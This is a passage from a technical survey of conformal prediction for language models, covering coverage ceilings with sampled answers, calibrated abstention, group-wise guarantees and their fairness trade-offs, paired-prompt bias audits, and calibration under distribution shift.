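The conformal proof doesn't remove this ceiling. On a multiple-choice question, the system can always reach its target by keeping every option, since one of them is right. With sampled answers, it can keep every group and still miss the target, because the right answer may not be among the samples.

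Azizi tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on six sets of short questions, with 50 answers per question and a 90% target. Coverage equaled the ceiling in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, and only two reached the target. On SimpleQA, a collection of factual questions, Qwen3-8B gave a right answer to 36.7% of the test questions, and its coverage was also 36.7%.

The average set for those questions contained only 1.77 groups. Kumar and colleagues found that a small set was a sign of a more reliable answer on multiple-choice questions, but with sampled answers it can also mean that the model made the same mistake 50 times.

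Larger models raise the ceiling. On the same questions, Qwen3-8B had at least one right answer among its samples 61.1% of the time, and Qwen3-32B 66.0%. The strongest models of 2026 would presumably do much better, but any model's ceiling depends on the questions people ask it.

An outside auditor can estimate the ceiling on coverage by sampling answers to questions with known answers, without seeing the model's weights or the developer's threshold. If a developer claims 90% coverage but the auditor finds a right answer among the samples for only 80% of comparable questions, the claim is false. The audit takes a lot of computation, since testing 1,000 questions with 50 samples each requires generating 50,000 answers.

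### Predicting which questions the model can answer

Azizi addresses the ceiling by limiting the guarantee to questions that look answerable. Before the model answers, a simple classifier uses the question to predict whether any sampled answer will be right. The developer then calibrates the threshold on the questions that pass.

The classifier makes mistakes. Let ρ be the share of questions it passes for which no sample is right. Azizi proves that coverage on the passed questions satisfies

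1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − ρ.

The upper limit is the sampling ceiling for these questions. The lower limit holds because a set fails only if no sample was right, which has probability ρ, or if the threshold cut off the right group, which has probability at most α. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, coverage is between 70% and 80%. If ρ is greater than α, no threshold can reach the target. An auditor can estimate ρ from a sample of passed questions with known answers.

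With a 90% target, mean coverage was 74% on the questions predicted to be answerable and 65% on all questions. The experiment covered 30 pairings of models and question sets, each split at random four times. The averages come from 78 of these 120 evaluations, in 27 pairings. They exclude cases where the classifier barely beat chance or had only one kind of question to learn from, so they may make the method look better than it is. Even in the remaining cases, the classifier ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

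The extra nine points come from setting difficult questions aside, not from improving any answers. Coverage on the remaining questions was still well below 90%.

Switching to another model of similar size might not help much either. Azizi compared models on the same questions and found that they agreed 81% of the time on whether a question was answerable. If their failures had been unrelated, they would have agreed 50–53% of the time.

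### Promising only what the samples allow

Li and colleagues keep all the questions and limit the guarantee instead. They first use the share of calibration questions without a right sample to estimate the minimum achievable risk, which is the error rate that would remain if the system returned every sample. If a developer asks for an error rate above this floor, the method calibrates a threshold to meet it. The method gives no guarantee for error rates below the floor.

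The experiments tested five models on six sets of 4,000 questions, with 20 samples per question. Coverage usually missed the target when the requested error rate was below the floor, and otherwise met it or came close. More samples lowered the floor, but by less with each addition.

The floor is an estimate, so it has a margin of error. With 2,000 calibration questions and a floor of 10%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. A developer who requests an error rate just above the estimated floor may therefore be requesting a rate slightly too low to achieve.

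Some other methods discard calibration questions for which every sample was wrong. The resulting guarantee applies only when a right answer is among the samples, and a user can't tell when that is. *MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps those questions and adds up the risk that no sample is right and the risk that the threshold removes every right one. If the first is at most 5% and the second at most 10%, the set fails at most 15% of the time. The proof for the second risk makes the extra assumption that the scores of known right answers behave like the scores of right answers the model produced itself.

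Their results also show how much the floor depends on what counts as right. They accepted an answer if a language model rated its similarity to the reference answer above a cutoff. The table gives the share of trivia questions for which Llama-3.1-8B produced no acceptable answer.

| Similarity cutoff | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
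| 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 7.6% |

With 20 samples, moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 raised the floor about seventeenfold. Quadrupling the samples roughly halved the floor. A developer could make a 1% error rate look achievable by choosing a lenient cutoff, so an auditor needs to read a sample of the accepted answers.

### Estimating what the model hasn't said yet

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) avoid the ceiling on coverage by letting a set include an "everything else" option, which stands for all the answers the model didn't give. A set with this option always covers the right answer, so the method can meet any target. The option tells the user almost nothing, so the difficulty is using it rarely.

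To decide when to add this option, the method estimates how much probability the model gives to answers it hasn't produced yet. It uses the classical Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of answers seen exactly once by the number of samples. In the Australian example, only Melbourne appeared once in ten samples, so the estimate is 10%. If all ten answers had been different, it would be 100%. Calibration determines how high the estimate must be before the option enters the set. The method also uses the number of answers seen exactly twice to judge whether another sample is worth drawing.

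Noorani and colleagues compared this with conformal language modeling, to which they added the same "everything else" option. On school mathematics problems, with a 95% target and the same average number of samples, 16% of their sets included "everything else", compared with 70% for conformal language modeling. On questions about geometric shapes, with a 60% target, the figures were 7% and 40%.

However, the Good–Turing estimate depends only on the model's answers, not on whether any of them is right. If a model answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, the estimate is zero even though the right answer is missing. Azizi found that the estimate was barely better than chance at detecting questions for which no sampled answer was right. It ranked such a question above an answerable one 55% of the time, compared with 78% for a detector trained for the task.

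Calibration still protected coverage, but it did so by adding the option to many of the sets. With a 90% target, Noorani and colleagues' calibration step added it to 85% of sets, and Azizi's detector added it to 46%. This comparison comes from Azizi, who was testing a new method against a competitor's and used a fixed 50 samples instead of the competitor's adaptive sampling. Even Azizi's detector was often wrong, since only 57% of the questions it flagged lacked a right answer.

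A report that counts "everything else" as a success should therefore also give the share of sets that contain an actual right answer. Azizi recommends reporting both figures, together with how often the system uses the "everything else" option.

### Letting the system decline

A system can also return a single answer when it seems reliable and otherwise say that it doesn't know. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, calibrate this choice. Their system samples several answers, picks the one that agrees with the most others, and declines if too few agree. The developer chooses the lowest agreement threshold for which

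(number of wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration questions. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, the system may give at most nine wrong answers. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of wrong answers given, which is what makes the proof work.

A system can meet any error target by declining every question, but meeting the target can limit how useful the system is. If all the samples agree on a wrong answer for 15% of questions, agreement can't distinguish those answers from unanimous right ones, and the system can meet a 10% error target only by declining everything.

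In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, the method kept the error rate within its bound. On a set of questions with long answers, it declined to answer less often than methods based on the answer's probability. On trivia questions with short answers, it did about as well.

The bound limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 200 and gets 80 of those wrong. Its error rate is 8% of all questions, which meets a 10% target, but 40% of its answers are wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the error rate among answered questions is more useful, because users can see whether the system has answered. An auditor who knows the share of questions answered can convert one rate to the other. In this example, the 10% target would allow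 up to 50% of answers to be wrong.

Directly bounding the error rate among answered questions is harder, because that rate doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. Suppose ten answers pass the threshold and one is wrong, an error rate of 10%. If a stricter threshold removes five right answers and leaves the wrong one, the rate rises to 20%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the standard proof therefore doesn't apply, and offers a guarantee that holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows.

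*COIN* (2025) instead computes an upper confidence limit on the error rate among answered calibration questions. This works with a finite number of questions but needs many. To establish an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence at a threshold fixed in advance, a developer needs at least 59 answered questions, even if every answer is correct. If the system answers one question in five, that means labeling about 300 questions.

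In Xu and colleagues' method, the developer chooses how often the system should answer, and the calibration questions then give a lower limit on how often its answers are right. The limit is approximately

(share of right answers kept) × (accuracy on all questions) / (share of questions answered).

If the model is right on 50% of all questions, and the system answers 60% of them while keeping 90% of the right answers, the limit is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.6, or 75%. The derivation treats accuracy on the calibration questions as the model's true accuracy. With 100 calibration questions and an accuracy of 50%, that estimate has a standard error of 5 points, so the limit is less certain than a guarantee should be.

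On average across six sets of questions, 75.0% of the answers the method gave were right. This was the best result among the methods compared, but a quarter of the answers were still wrong. The method's confidence score also uses the network's hidden states, which outsiders can't see in a commercial assistant.

### Essays, plans and computer programs

Grouping by meaning works when there are only a few different answers. Two good essays on the same subject rarely mean the same thing, so ten essays would form ten groups of one. The group sizes would then give no information, and the Good–Turing estimate would be 100% even if all ten essays were excellent.

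A developer can instead define an acceptability test that many different outputs could pass. Quach and colleagues did this for their longer texts. They accepted a chest X-ray report if an automatic labeler assigned it the same 14 labels as a radiologist's report, and a news summary if its wording overlapped enough with a human summary. Such tests make the theorem apply to free text, but the guarantee covers only what the test measures. For example, a summary that leaves out "not" can share most of its words with the reference but reverse its meaning.

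Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues allow two answers to match if they are equally correct, even when they mean different things. If someone asks for any European capital, London matches Paris. The same definition could cover two equally good travel plans, but someone would have to build a reliable way to recognize that they match. The experiments used only questions with reference answers.

Even with a good test, a set of essays is awkward to use. The guarantee is only that at least one of them is acceptable, so the user has to read them all to find it. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* returns a single complete text instead. Another language model scores each claim in a text, assuming that the earlier claims are correct, and the system multiplies the scores. It discards texts whose product is below a calibrated threshold, then either picks one of the rest at random or, with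 some probability, declines to answer. If no text passes, it always declines.

This keeps an argument whole, whereas a filter might remove one of its steps. But the error rate among the texts that users receive can again be higher than the target. The method was tested on biographies and mathematics, where people can label claims as true or false, but an essay can argue badly even if all its claims are true.

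Outputs that a machine can check are easier to handle. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to help select answers to mathematical problems and bounds the error rate among those selected. If the proof search fails, the method leaves the answer unresolved instead of counting it as wrong. The bound covers the whole frozen procedure, including the translation of each problem into Lean's language, which matters because a valid proof of a mistranslated problem doesn't show that the answer to the original is correct.

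A developer could define an acceptable computer program as one that passes a fixed set of tests. Very different programs could then count as acceptable, though the guarantee wouldn't cover faults that the tests miss. Plans are harder to judge, because their quality often depends on what happens when someone carries them out. Records of past plans show how the chosen plan turned out, but not whether the alternatives would have worked.

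## Error rates for groups and the search for the sources of bias

If a system's prediction sets have 95% coverage for 80% of its users and 70% for the rest, overall coverage is 90%, but the sets miss the right answer six times as often for the smaller group.

The direct remedy is to calibrate each group separately. The developer runs the split conformal procedure on each group's labeled cases and uses the resulting threshold for new cases from that group. The ranking proof then applies within each group, so each gets its own 90% guarantee.

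*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) compares using one threshold for all messages with using separate thresholds for spam and legitimate mail, in a spam filter with a 5% error target. With 999 calibration messages and one threshold, the prediction sets missed the right label for 3.6% of legitimate messages and 9.1% of spam, on average over eight runs. With separate thresholds, they missed it for about 5% of both.

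Separate calibration needs labeled cases in every group. Vovk advises against groups with fewer than about 100 cases. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a user is over 65 or is writing in a second language, produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups. Having 100 cases in each takes at least 102,400 labeled answers, and a random sample would need more because the groups won't be equally common. To include 100 cases of a combination that describes one user in 10,000, it would need about a million.

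The system also has to identify which group a new case belongs to. An assistant can usually identify a request for a biography of a woman, but it often has no information about the sex, age or race of the person asking. A developer who wants equal coverage across groups of users has to collect or guess that information, and many users would object to either.

### Why no method can cover every individual

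If the groups keep getting smaller, each possible input eventually needs its own guarantee. Vovk proved, using an idea from Lei and Wasserman, that no method can give useful guarantees of this kind without assumptions about the data.

For example, suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for each individual input, whatever the data look like, and one input is a four-option question that is unlikely ever to recur exactly.

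1. Take a region of very similar questions around the new one, so small that the calibration set almost certainly contains none of them.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical except that the right answer to every question in this region is C.
3. The calibration data look the same in both worlds, so the method returns C equally often in both.
4. In the second world, the promise requires the set to contain C at least 90% of the time. The set must therefore contain C at least 90% of the time in the real world too.
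5. The same argument works for A, B and D. The set contains each option at least 90% of the time, so it has at least 3.6 options on average.

That is no better than choosing options at random. If the answer is a number, the prediction interval has infinite expected length. A filter that deletes doubtful claims has to delete everything at least 90% of the time, because every claim about the new topic could be false.

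The argument fails for inputs that recur. If thousands of people ask the same question, a developer can calibrate on the earlier copies. It also fails if the developer assumes that similar questions have similar error rates, because the second world violates that assumption. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) notes that Lei and Wasserman also proved a strong positive result in the limit of unlimited data. But an auditor with a finite sample can't confirm how smoothly error rates vary from one question to the next.

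Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether ignoring very small groups would help. They required 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, including groups nobody has named. A crude way to achieve this is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%. Even if all the errors then fall in one group that makes up 10% of the population, its error rate is 0.5% divided by 10%, or 5%. The resulting prediction sets are usually very large, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better. To get smaller sets, a developer has to say in advance which groups matter.

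### Guarantees for a chosen list of groups

The groups on the list can overlap. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, begin by rewriting coverage for every individual as a collection of averages. Let C be 1 if the prediction set contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Coverage is exactly 1 − α for every input X if and only if

E[f(X) (C − (1 − α))] = 0

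for every function f, where E means the average over all cases. If f(X) is always 1, the equation says that overall coverage is right. If f(X) is 1 for users over 65 and 0 for everyone else, it says that coverage is right for users over 65. No useful method can satisfy the equation for all functions, so the developer chooses a limited class, such as one function for each group and the weighted sums of these.

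The threshold then becomes a sum of adjustments, so a user who is over 65 and writes in a second language gets one for age and one for language. The method fits these adjustments by quantile regression, which for α = 0.1 penalizes a threshold that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high. The fit includes the new case with a trial score, for the same reason that the ordinary formula counts n + 1 cases instead of n.

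With k groups and n labeled cases, coverage in a group that makes up a share p of the population is at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + k/((n + 1)p).

Ten yes-or-no attributes give 20 overlapping groups. If a group contains 10% of users and the coverage target is 90%, 10,000 labeled cases keep the group's coverage between 90% and 92%. With 1,000 cases, the upper limit exceeds 100% and so has no effect. Coverage is still at least 90%, but the prediction sets may be much larger than necessary.

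Using 20 groups instead of 1,024 gives no guarantee for the combinations. Suppose coverage is 80% for older second-language users and for younger native speakers, and 100% for the other two combinations. If all four are equally common, coverage is 90% among older users, younger users, second-language users and native speakers, so an auditor who checked only those four groups would miss the combinations with 80% coverage.

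In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied the method to filtering claims. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages and grouped the people by page views in one month. They set the filter to leave at most three false claims in a biography 90% of the time. The error rate varied with page popularity when they used one threshold for everyone, but it stayed close to the target for all five groups when they used the group adjustments. The adjusted filter achieved this by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

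Groups can therefore have equal error rates and still receive unequal service. A reader who asks about an obscure person gets a shorter biography, so if some communities have fewer famous members, biographies of their members will be shorter on average.

Cherian and colleagues offer two ways to keep more of the text. One learns how to combine several confidence scores so that the filter deletes less. On medical questions with a 90% target, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. The other lets the guaranteed level vary between answers. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee meant deleting nearly the whole answer, but the filter could keep almost all of it if the guarantee dropped to 63%. The stated levels are guaranteed to be right on average within each chosen group. Among answers about heart disease with stated levels between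 70% and 80%, for example, between 70% and 80% would be free of false claims. A user would know that some answers are less reliable, though 63% is a poor basis for a medical decision. GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled the medical claims using reference answers, many of which came from a language model.

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, studied demographic groups directly. They also used biographies, and derived attributes such as whether the text describes a man or a woman. Standard methods worked well over the whole dataset but broke down in particular groups. One of their corrections repairs the threshold group by group:

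1. Start with the ordinary conformal threshold for everyone.
2. Find the group whose coverage is furthest from the target, giving more weight to larger groups.
3. Recompute the threshold for the members of that group.
4. Repeat until the results on the calibration set stop improving.

A person can belong to several groups, so a repair for one group may disturb another, and the procedure has to repeat. Using the group information consistently improved coverage within groups without reducing it overall. Liu and Wu stopped the repairs earlier than the standard theory prescribes because they found its stopping rule too conservative, so their improvement is more an experimental result than a proven bound. The improvement applies to groups of people described in the biographies, so it doesn't show whether the people requesting the biographies get equally accurate answers.

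### Filters that adapt to the prompt

Two methods from 2026 adjust the threshold without a list of groups. In April, Rubashevskii and colleagues trained a small network to predict from a prompt's embedding how strict the filter needs to be. They divide each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction and calibrate one threshold for the adjusted scores. The proof holds even if the predictions are bad, because the network is trained on data not used for calibration.

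They tested it on 300 answers in each of eight subjects, such as cities, books and historical events, with a coverage target of 80%. The table shows how far coverage in a subject was from 80% on average.

| Method | Needs the subject? | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | No | 3.60 points | 6.45 points |
| Prompt-adaptive threshold | No | 0.87 points | 0.85 points |
| Separate threshold for each subject | Yes | 0.33 points | 0.50 points |

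With one threshold, Gemma's coverage ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for movies. The adaptive version brought both within about a point of 80%. These figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data, but a developer calibrates only once. In a single split, the adaptive version's coverage for a subject typically differed from its average by about 5 or 6 points, more than with one threshold.

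The adaptive filter shifts deletions between subjects without reducing them. Both versions removed about 80–90% of all claims in most subjects, including more than 80% of the correct ones. The formal guarantee still holds only on average over all prompts. The researchers observed even coverage in eight subjects, and an auditor interested in another grouping would have to measure coverage for that grouping.

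In March, Ye and colleagues applied the framework of Gibbs and colleagues to sets of sampled answers. They adjust the threshold to how difficult a prompt looks, judging this mainly from the scores a separate verifier model gives the answers. On school mathematics problems with a 95% target, coverage in the worst of five difficulty groups was 79.9% with the same threshold for every prompt and 88.5% with the adaptive one. The average set shrank from 4.73 answers to 2.35. Much of the reduction probably comes from an extra step that cuts each set off after its best answer, since a more cautious version without this step averaged 4.59.

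On these problems, the much simpler rule of returning only the top-ranked answer did nearly as well, with 96.4% coverage overall and 86.5% in the worst group. On trivia questions with an 80% target, the basic adaptive version covered only 76.2% overall and barely improved coverage in the worse of two groups, from 65.1% to 65.4%. The cautious version reached 80.1% overall and 76.3% in the worse group, but its sets were about a fifth larger than those from a single threshold.

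Neither study grouped people. Adapting the threshold to difficulty would help a demographic group if the group's questions are harder for the model and the features reflect this. If the model is wrong about a group but those answers look as consistent and score as well as any others, the threshold won't change.

### When equal coverage makes outcomes less equal

Researchers have generally treated equal coverage as the standard of fairness for prediction sets. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether it leads to equal outcomes when people use the sets to make decisions. They recruited 600 participants for three tasks:

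- identifying a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, with the people in the photographs grouped by age
- identifying a person's occupation from a written biography, grouped by gender
- identifying the emotion in an actor's voice, grouped by gender

The researchers randomly assigned the 200 participants in each task to four conditions. Participants in one condition received no help. Those in the other three saw a model's prediction sets, made with a single conformal threshold, a separate conformal threshold for each group, or a nonconformal method that fixes the average number of options. All three methods aimed for 90% coverage. Each participant answered 50 questions after some practice.

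Cresswell and colleagues measured how much the sets raised each group's odds of a correct answer, compared with no help. They then divided the largest group improvement by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means the sets helped all groups equally.

| Task | Method | Largest gap in coverage | Largest gap in set size | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | One threshold | 11.4 points | 0.75 options | 1.26 |
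| Photographs | Threshold for each group | 2.6 points | 3.16 options | 1.51 |
| Photographs | Fixed average size | 5.8 points | 1.10 options | 1.11 |
| Biographies | One threshold | 2.7 points | 0.03 options | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Threshold for each group | 0.0 points | 0.43 options | 1.33 |
| Biographies | Fixed average size | 3.3 points | 0.01 options | 1.34 |
| Voices | One threshold | 3.9 points | 0.07 options | 1.01 |
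| Voices | Threshold for each group | 0.6 points | 0.71 options | 1.28 |
| Voices | Fixed average size | 2.8 points | 0.12 options | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, group thresholds made coverage more equal but benefits less equal than a single threshold did. In the photograph task, the model was most accurate on younger people. Group thresholds raised participants' odds of being right by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people, though the 9% drop was not statistically significant.

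The likely reason is the size of the sets. If a model is less accurate for a group, the only way to raise that group's coverage is to put more options in its sets. Group thresholds therefore produce larger sets for the groups where the model is least accurate than for everyone else. Earlier work by the same team found that people benefit most from a set with a single option.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing the average size of the sets, or how often a set contains a single option, because unequal benefits were associated with unequal set sizes and showed no clear relation to coverage. But none of the conditions was designed to equalize size across groups, so the recommendation is untested. The table also shows an exception on the biographies, where fixing the average size gave men and women sets of almost identical size, but the ratio of benefits was 1.34, the highest for that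 task. The ratios are descriptive, and with 50 people in each condition, some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

Equal set size would also have a drawback, because the sets for the harder group would miss the right answer more often. This matters when people treat the sets as complete lists. A pharmacist choosing among four possible explanations for a patient's symptoms may never consider a fifth. Which standard is fairer depends on whether people treat the sets as suggestions or as complete lists, so auditors can't decide it from coverage alone. They would need to report coverage and set size for each group and, where possible, how accurate people are when they use the sets.

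The experiments involved choosing from a short list of labels, so the same ratios may not apply to free text. The biography filter does have a similar trade-off, because it reduces errors about obscure people by giving readers less information.

### Bias without a wrong answer

Everything so far concerns errors, but an assistant can treat groups differently without making any. It might write more warmly about one applicant than about another with the same record. It might assume that a nurse is a woman, or refuse a question about one religion and answer the same question about another. A biography can contain only true claims and still be biased, for example if it has three sentences about a politician's arrest and one about their twenty years in office.

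Coverage can't measure any of this, because it counts how often an output matches or contains a correct answer, and a letter of recommendation has no correct tone to match. A filter based on factual support would keep all three sentences about the arrest.

One replacement is a harm score. Cherian and colleagues point out that their method can bound any suitable measure of loss, including toxic or discriminatory content. The developer needs calibration answers that people have rated for harm and a limit λ on the acceptable score. The filter then removes content so that, within each chosen group,

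P(harm score ≤ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof requires that an empty answer has a harm score of zero and that removing content never raises the score. A count of insults meets both conditions, but scores for other kinds of bias don't. Deleting the sentence about the politician's twenty years in office makes the biography more slanted, so removing text can raise a score for slant. And if an empty answer counts as harmless, an assistant that refuses every question about one religion satisfies the guarantee, so an auditor would have to measure refusals separately.

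Paired prompts don't require a correct answer. The auditor writes two requests that differ only in the group they name, such as requests for a reference letter for Emily and for Jamal, and compares the responses. Refusals can simply be counted. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the assistant refuses only the first request in 40 and only the second in 20. The refusal rates differ by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8, which is fairly strong evidence of unequal treatment.

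An auditor could also apply split conformal prediction to the pairs. Each pair's score is the difference between its two responses in tone or some other rating. With 99 calibration pairs and α = 0.1, a new pair's difference has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration difference. The guarantee requires no reference answers, but the new pair must be exchangeable with the calibration pairs. Real users don't send requests in pairs, so the auditor has to construct the pairs from realistic requests.

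Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so an auditor using paired prompts should also send identical requests twice and see how much those responses differ. Some differences between paired responses are justified, since good advice about cancer screening depends on a patient's sex. A name can also suggest age, class or nationality as well as race, which makes it hard to tell which of these affected the response. Still, paired prompts are among the easiest checks for an outsider to run, because they require only ordinary access to the assistant.

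### Tracing a bias to training data

After finding a bias, an auditor looks for its cause. Influence functions seem suited to this, but in retraining experiments on small models they often ranked loosely related sentences above the ones that mattered.

The usual version can also miss the sources of bias, because it estimates how each training example affects the loss on a particular text, and that loss depends on every word. For the sentence "The nurse said she was tired", the highest-scoring examples may be about hospitals or tiredness and have nothing to do with the assumption that nurses are women. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Concept Influence* (Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows that loss-based influence tends to find examples tied to generic concepts in the query, while influence on a measure of the concept itself finds the trait more directly.

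To adapt the influence formula, the auditor only has to replace the loss on a text with a number φ that describes the model's behavior and changes smoothly with its weights, such as how strongly its hidden states express a trait. If φ measures how strongly the model associates nurses with women, a negative result means that removing the training example would weaken the association. The auditor first needs a good measure of the trait, because if φ also responds to hospitals, the ranking of training examples will too.

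A matched pair of sentences gives a simpler measure. The auditor can set φ to the log-probability of "she" minus that of "he" after "The nurse said", so that what the two sentences share has little effect on the ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues used the same kind of contrast for grammar, with mixed results. Gender stereotypes are probably harder to trace, because they can come from millions of ordinary sentences that each contribute very little.

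Deleting the top-ranked documents may therefore change little, as happened with toxicity. A ranking could still help find a concentrated source, such as a batch of fine-tuning answers in which one contractor always made the nurse a woman. An auditor could confirm the source by rewriting the batch and retraining the model.

Unequal error rates can also come from gaps in the training text. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on factual questions and how often the people or things involved appear together in the training text. This may be why biographies of obscure people contain more errors. Influence functions rank only existing training examples, so they can't identify missing ones. If the corpus is published, an auditor could count how often it mentions members of each group and check whether the error rate falls as the count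 rises.

### Whether retrieval adds to a bias or reduces it

Retrieval can reduce bias or add to it. An assistant that has little information about a community may rely on stereotypes, and a good article could replace them with facts. But search results can also contain the stereotypes, or come mostly from sites where members of that community rarely write.

Turning search on and off for a set of paired prompts would show the total effect, but not whether the search engine or the model is responsible. To separate them, an experimenter can save the passages retrieved for each prompt in a pair and then run all four combinations of prompt and passages. If two users ask the same question about mortgages and give different ages, the test works as follows:

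| | Passages found for the younger user | Passages found for the older user |
|---|---|---|
| Younger user's prompt | Ordinary answer | Effect of changing the passages |
| Older user's prompt | Effect of changing the stated age | Ordinary answer |

Comparing the answers within a row shows the effect of the search results, and comparing them within a column shows how the model's answers to the two users differ when it is given the same passages. Suppose raters find that the two users' ordinary answers differ by 0.5 points in helpfulness, but by only 0.1 when both users get the same passages. Most of the gap then comes from the search, and retraining the model would do little to close it.

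The test works best when the group is the one the user belongs to. If the prompts ask about two different religions, giving the model pages about the wrong religion produces answers that aren't worth comparing. The test also requires control over the passages, which outsiders usually lack when an assistant uses its built-in search. They can still compare the two users' answers and the pages each answer cites.

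## Unfamiliar inputs: corrected calibration and the SDM verifier

Calibrating a group separately requires labeled cases from that group, and the developer has none for a kind of request that first appears after calibration. Suppose a pharmacy assistant's prediction sets have 90% coverage on familiar questions. A regulator then approves a new class of drugs. Questions about these drugs soon make up a tenth of all requests, and their prediction sets always miss the right answer. Overall coverage falls to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 0% = 81%, and the error rate rises from 10% to 19%.

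Aiming higher doesn't help much. If the developer raises coverage on the familiar questions to 99%, overall coverage is still only 89.1%.

Distribution shift takes several forms. Under covariate shift, the mix of questions changes, but the right answer to each stays the same. Under concept shift, the right answers change, for example when a new trial shows that two drugs are dangerous together. A new model version changes the model's scores while the questions and right answers stay the same, so the old threshold may be too low or too high.

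### Weighted conformal prediction

In 2019, Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas adapted conformal prediction to covariate shift. Their method gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new requests. The weight of a question x is

w(x) = (probability of x among new requests) / (probability of x among calibration questions).

The developer then sets the threshold as follows:

1. Compute the weight of every calibration question and of the new question, and divide each by the sum of them all.
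2. Sort the calibration questions by score, from smallest to largest.
3. Add up their weights in that order until the total reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold. If the total never gets that high, keep every option.

With equal weights, this is the ordinary procedure. The proof is similar, except that the chance that the new case is a particular one of the n + 1 cases is proportional to that case's weight, instead of being the same for all of them.

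For example, suppose 90 of 100 calibration questions are about old drugs and 10 are about new ones, but half of the requests the assistant receives in use are about new drugs. Each old-drug question gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each new-drug question gets 0.5/0.1, or 5, so a new-drug question counts nine times as much. The threshold therefore depends heavily on ten questions, and a standard formula for effective sample size makes the weighted set equivalent to only about 36 unweighted questions.

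The method needs a sample of new requests but not their right answers, so the developer doesn't have to label them. To estimate the weights, the developer can train a classifier to tell new requests from calibration questions. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both and gives a request a probability p of being new, the request's estimated weight is p/(1 − p). An auditor can use the same classifier to test whether the new requests and calibration questions are exchangeable, since they aren't if it can easily tell them apart.

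The method fails when the calibration set contains nothing like the new requests. The true weight of a question about the new drugs is then infinite, so the correct procedure keeps every option. But the estimated weight will usually be finite, so the software may return a threshold that looks ordinary but has no basis. The weights are also hard to estimate for text, because a classifier can pick up on trivial differences, such as dates, and give extreme weights to questions that the model handles as well as before.

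### A bound on lost coverage

In 2023, Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani asked how much coverage a developer can lose when the cases aren't exchangeable. They proved that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ δᵢ.

The developer chooses a weight for each calibration case in advance, usually between 0 and 1, and the new case has weight 1. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights, including the new case's, gives w̃ᵢ. The term δᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the data and the joint distribution after calibration case i and the new case trade places. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Ulmer and colleagues used a version of this bound for next-token prediction.

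In the pharmacy example, a tenth of the requests are of a kind missing from the calibration set, so δᵢ is 0.1 for every calibration case. With 99 cases of equal weight, each w̃ᵢ is 1/100 and the weighted sum of the δᵢ is 0.099. The bound is 80.1%, just below the actual coverage of 81%.

Giving less weight to old cases can reduce the loss when requests change gradually. Suppose a developer has labeled one question a day for 999 days, and a question that is k days old has δ = 0.001k. With equal weights, the sum is about 0.50, so the guarantee falls from 90% to 40%. With weights of 0.99ᵏ, the sum is about 0.10 and the guarantee is 80%. However, the threshold then depends mostly on recent cases, and the 999 questions provide only about as much information as 200 equally weighted ones.

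This calculation requires δ, which a developer rarely knows. The theorem allows δ to measure changes in the scores instead of the text, which makes δ easier to estimate and excludes changes in wording that don't affect the scores. But computing the scores of new cases requires their correct answers, and a developer with enough labeled new cases could recalibrate on them instead. The bound is therefore mainly useful for working out how much damage a given shift could do.

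### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès took a different approach in 2021. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, changes the threshold whenever the system learns whether it was right. After request t, it updates the working error rate αₜ by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and the developer chooses the step size γ. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. One miss cancels nine successes, so the rate is stable when the system misses one request in ten.

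The guarantee makes no assumption about the data. Adding up the updates over T requests gives

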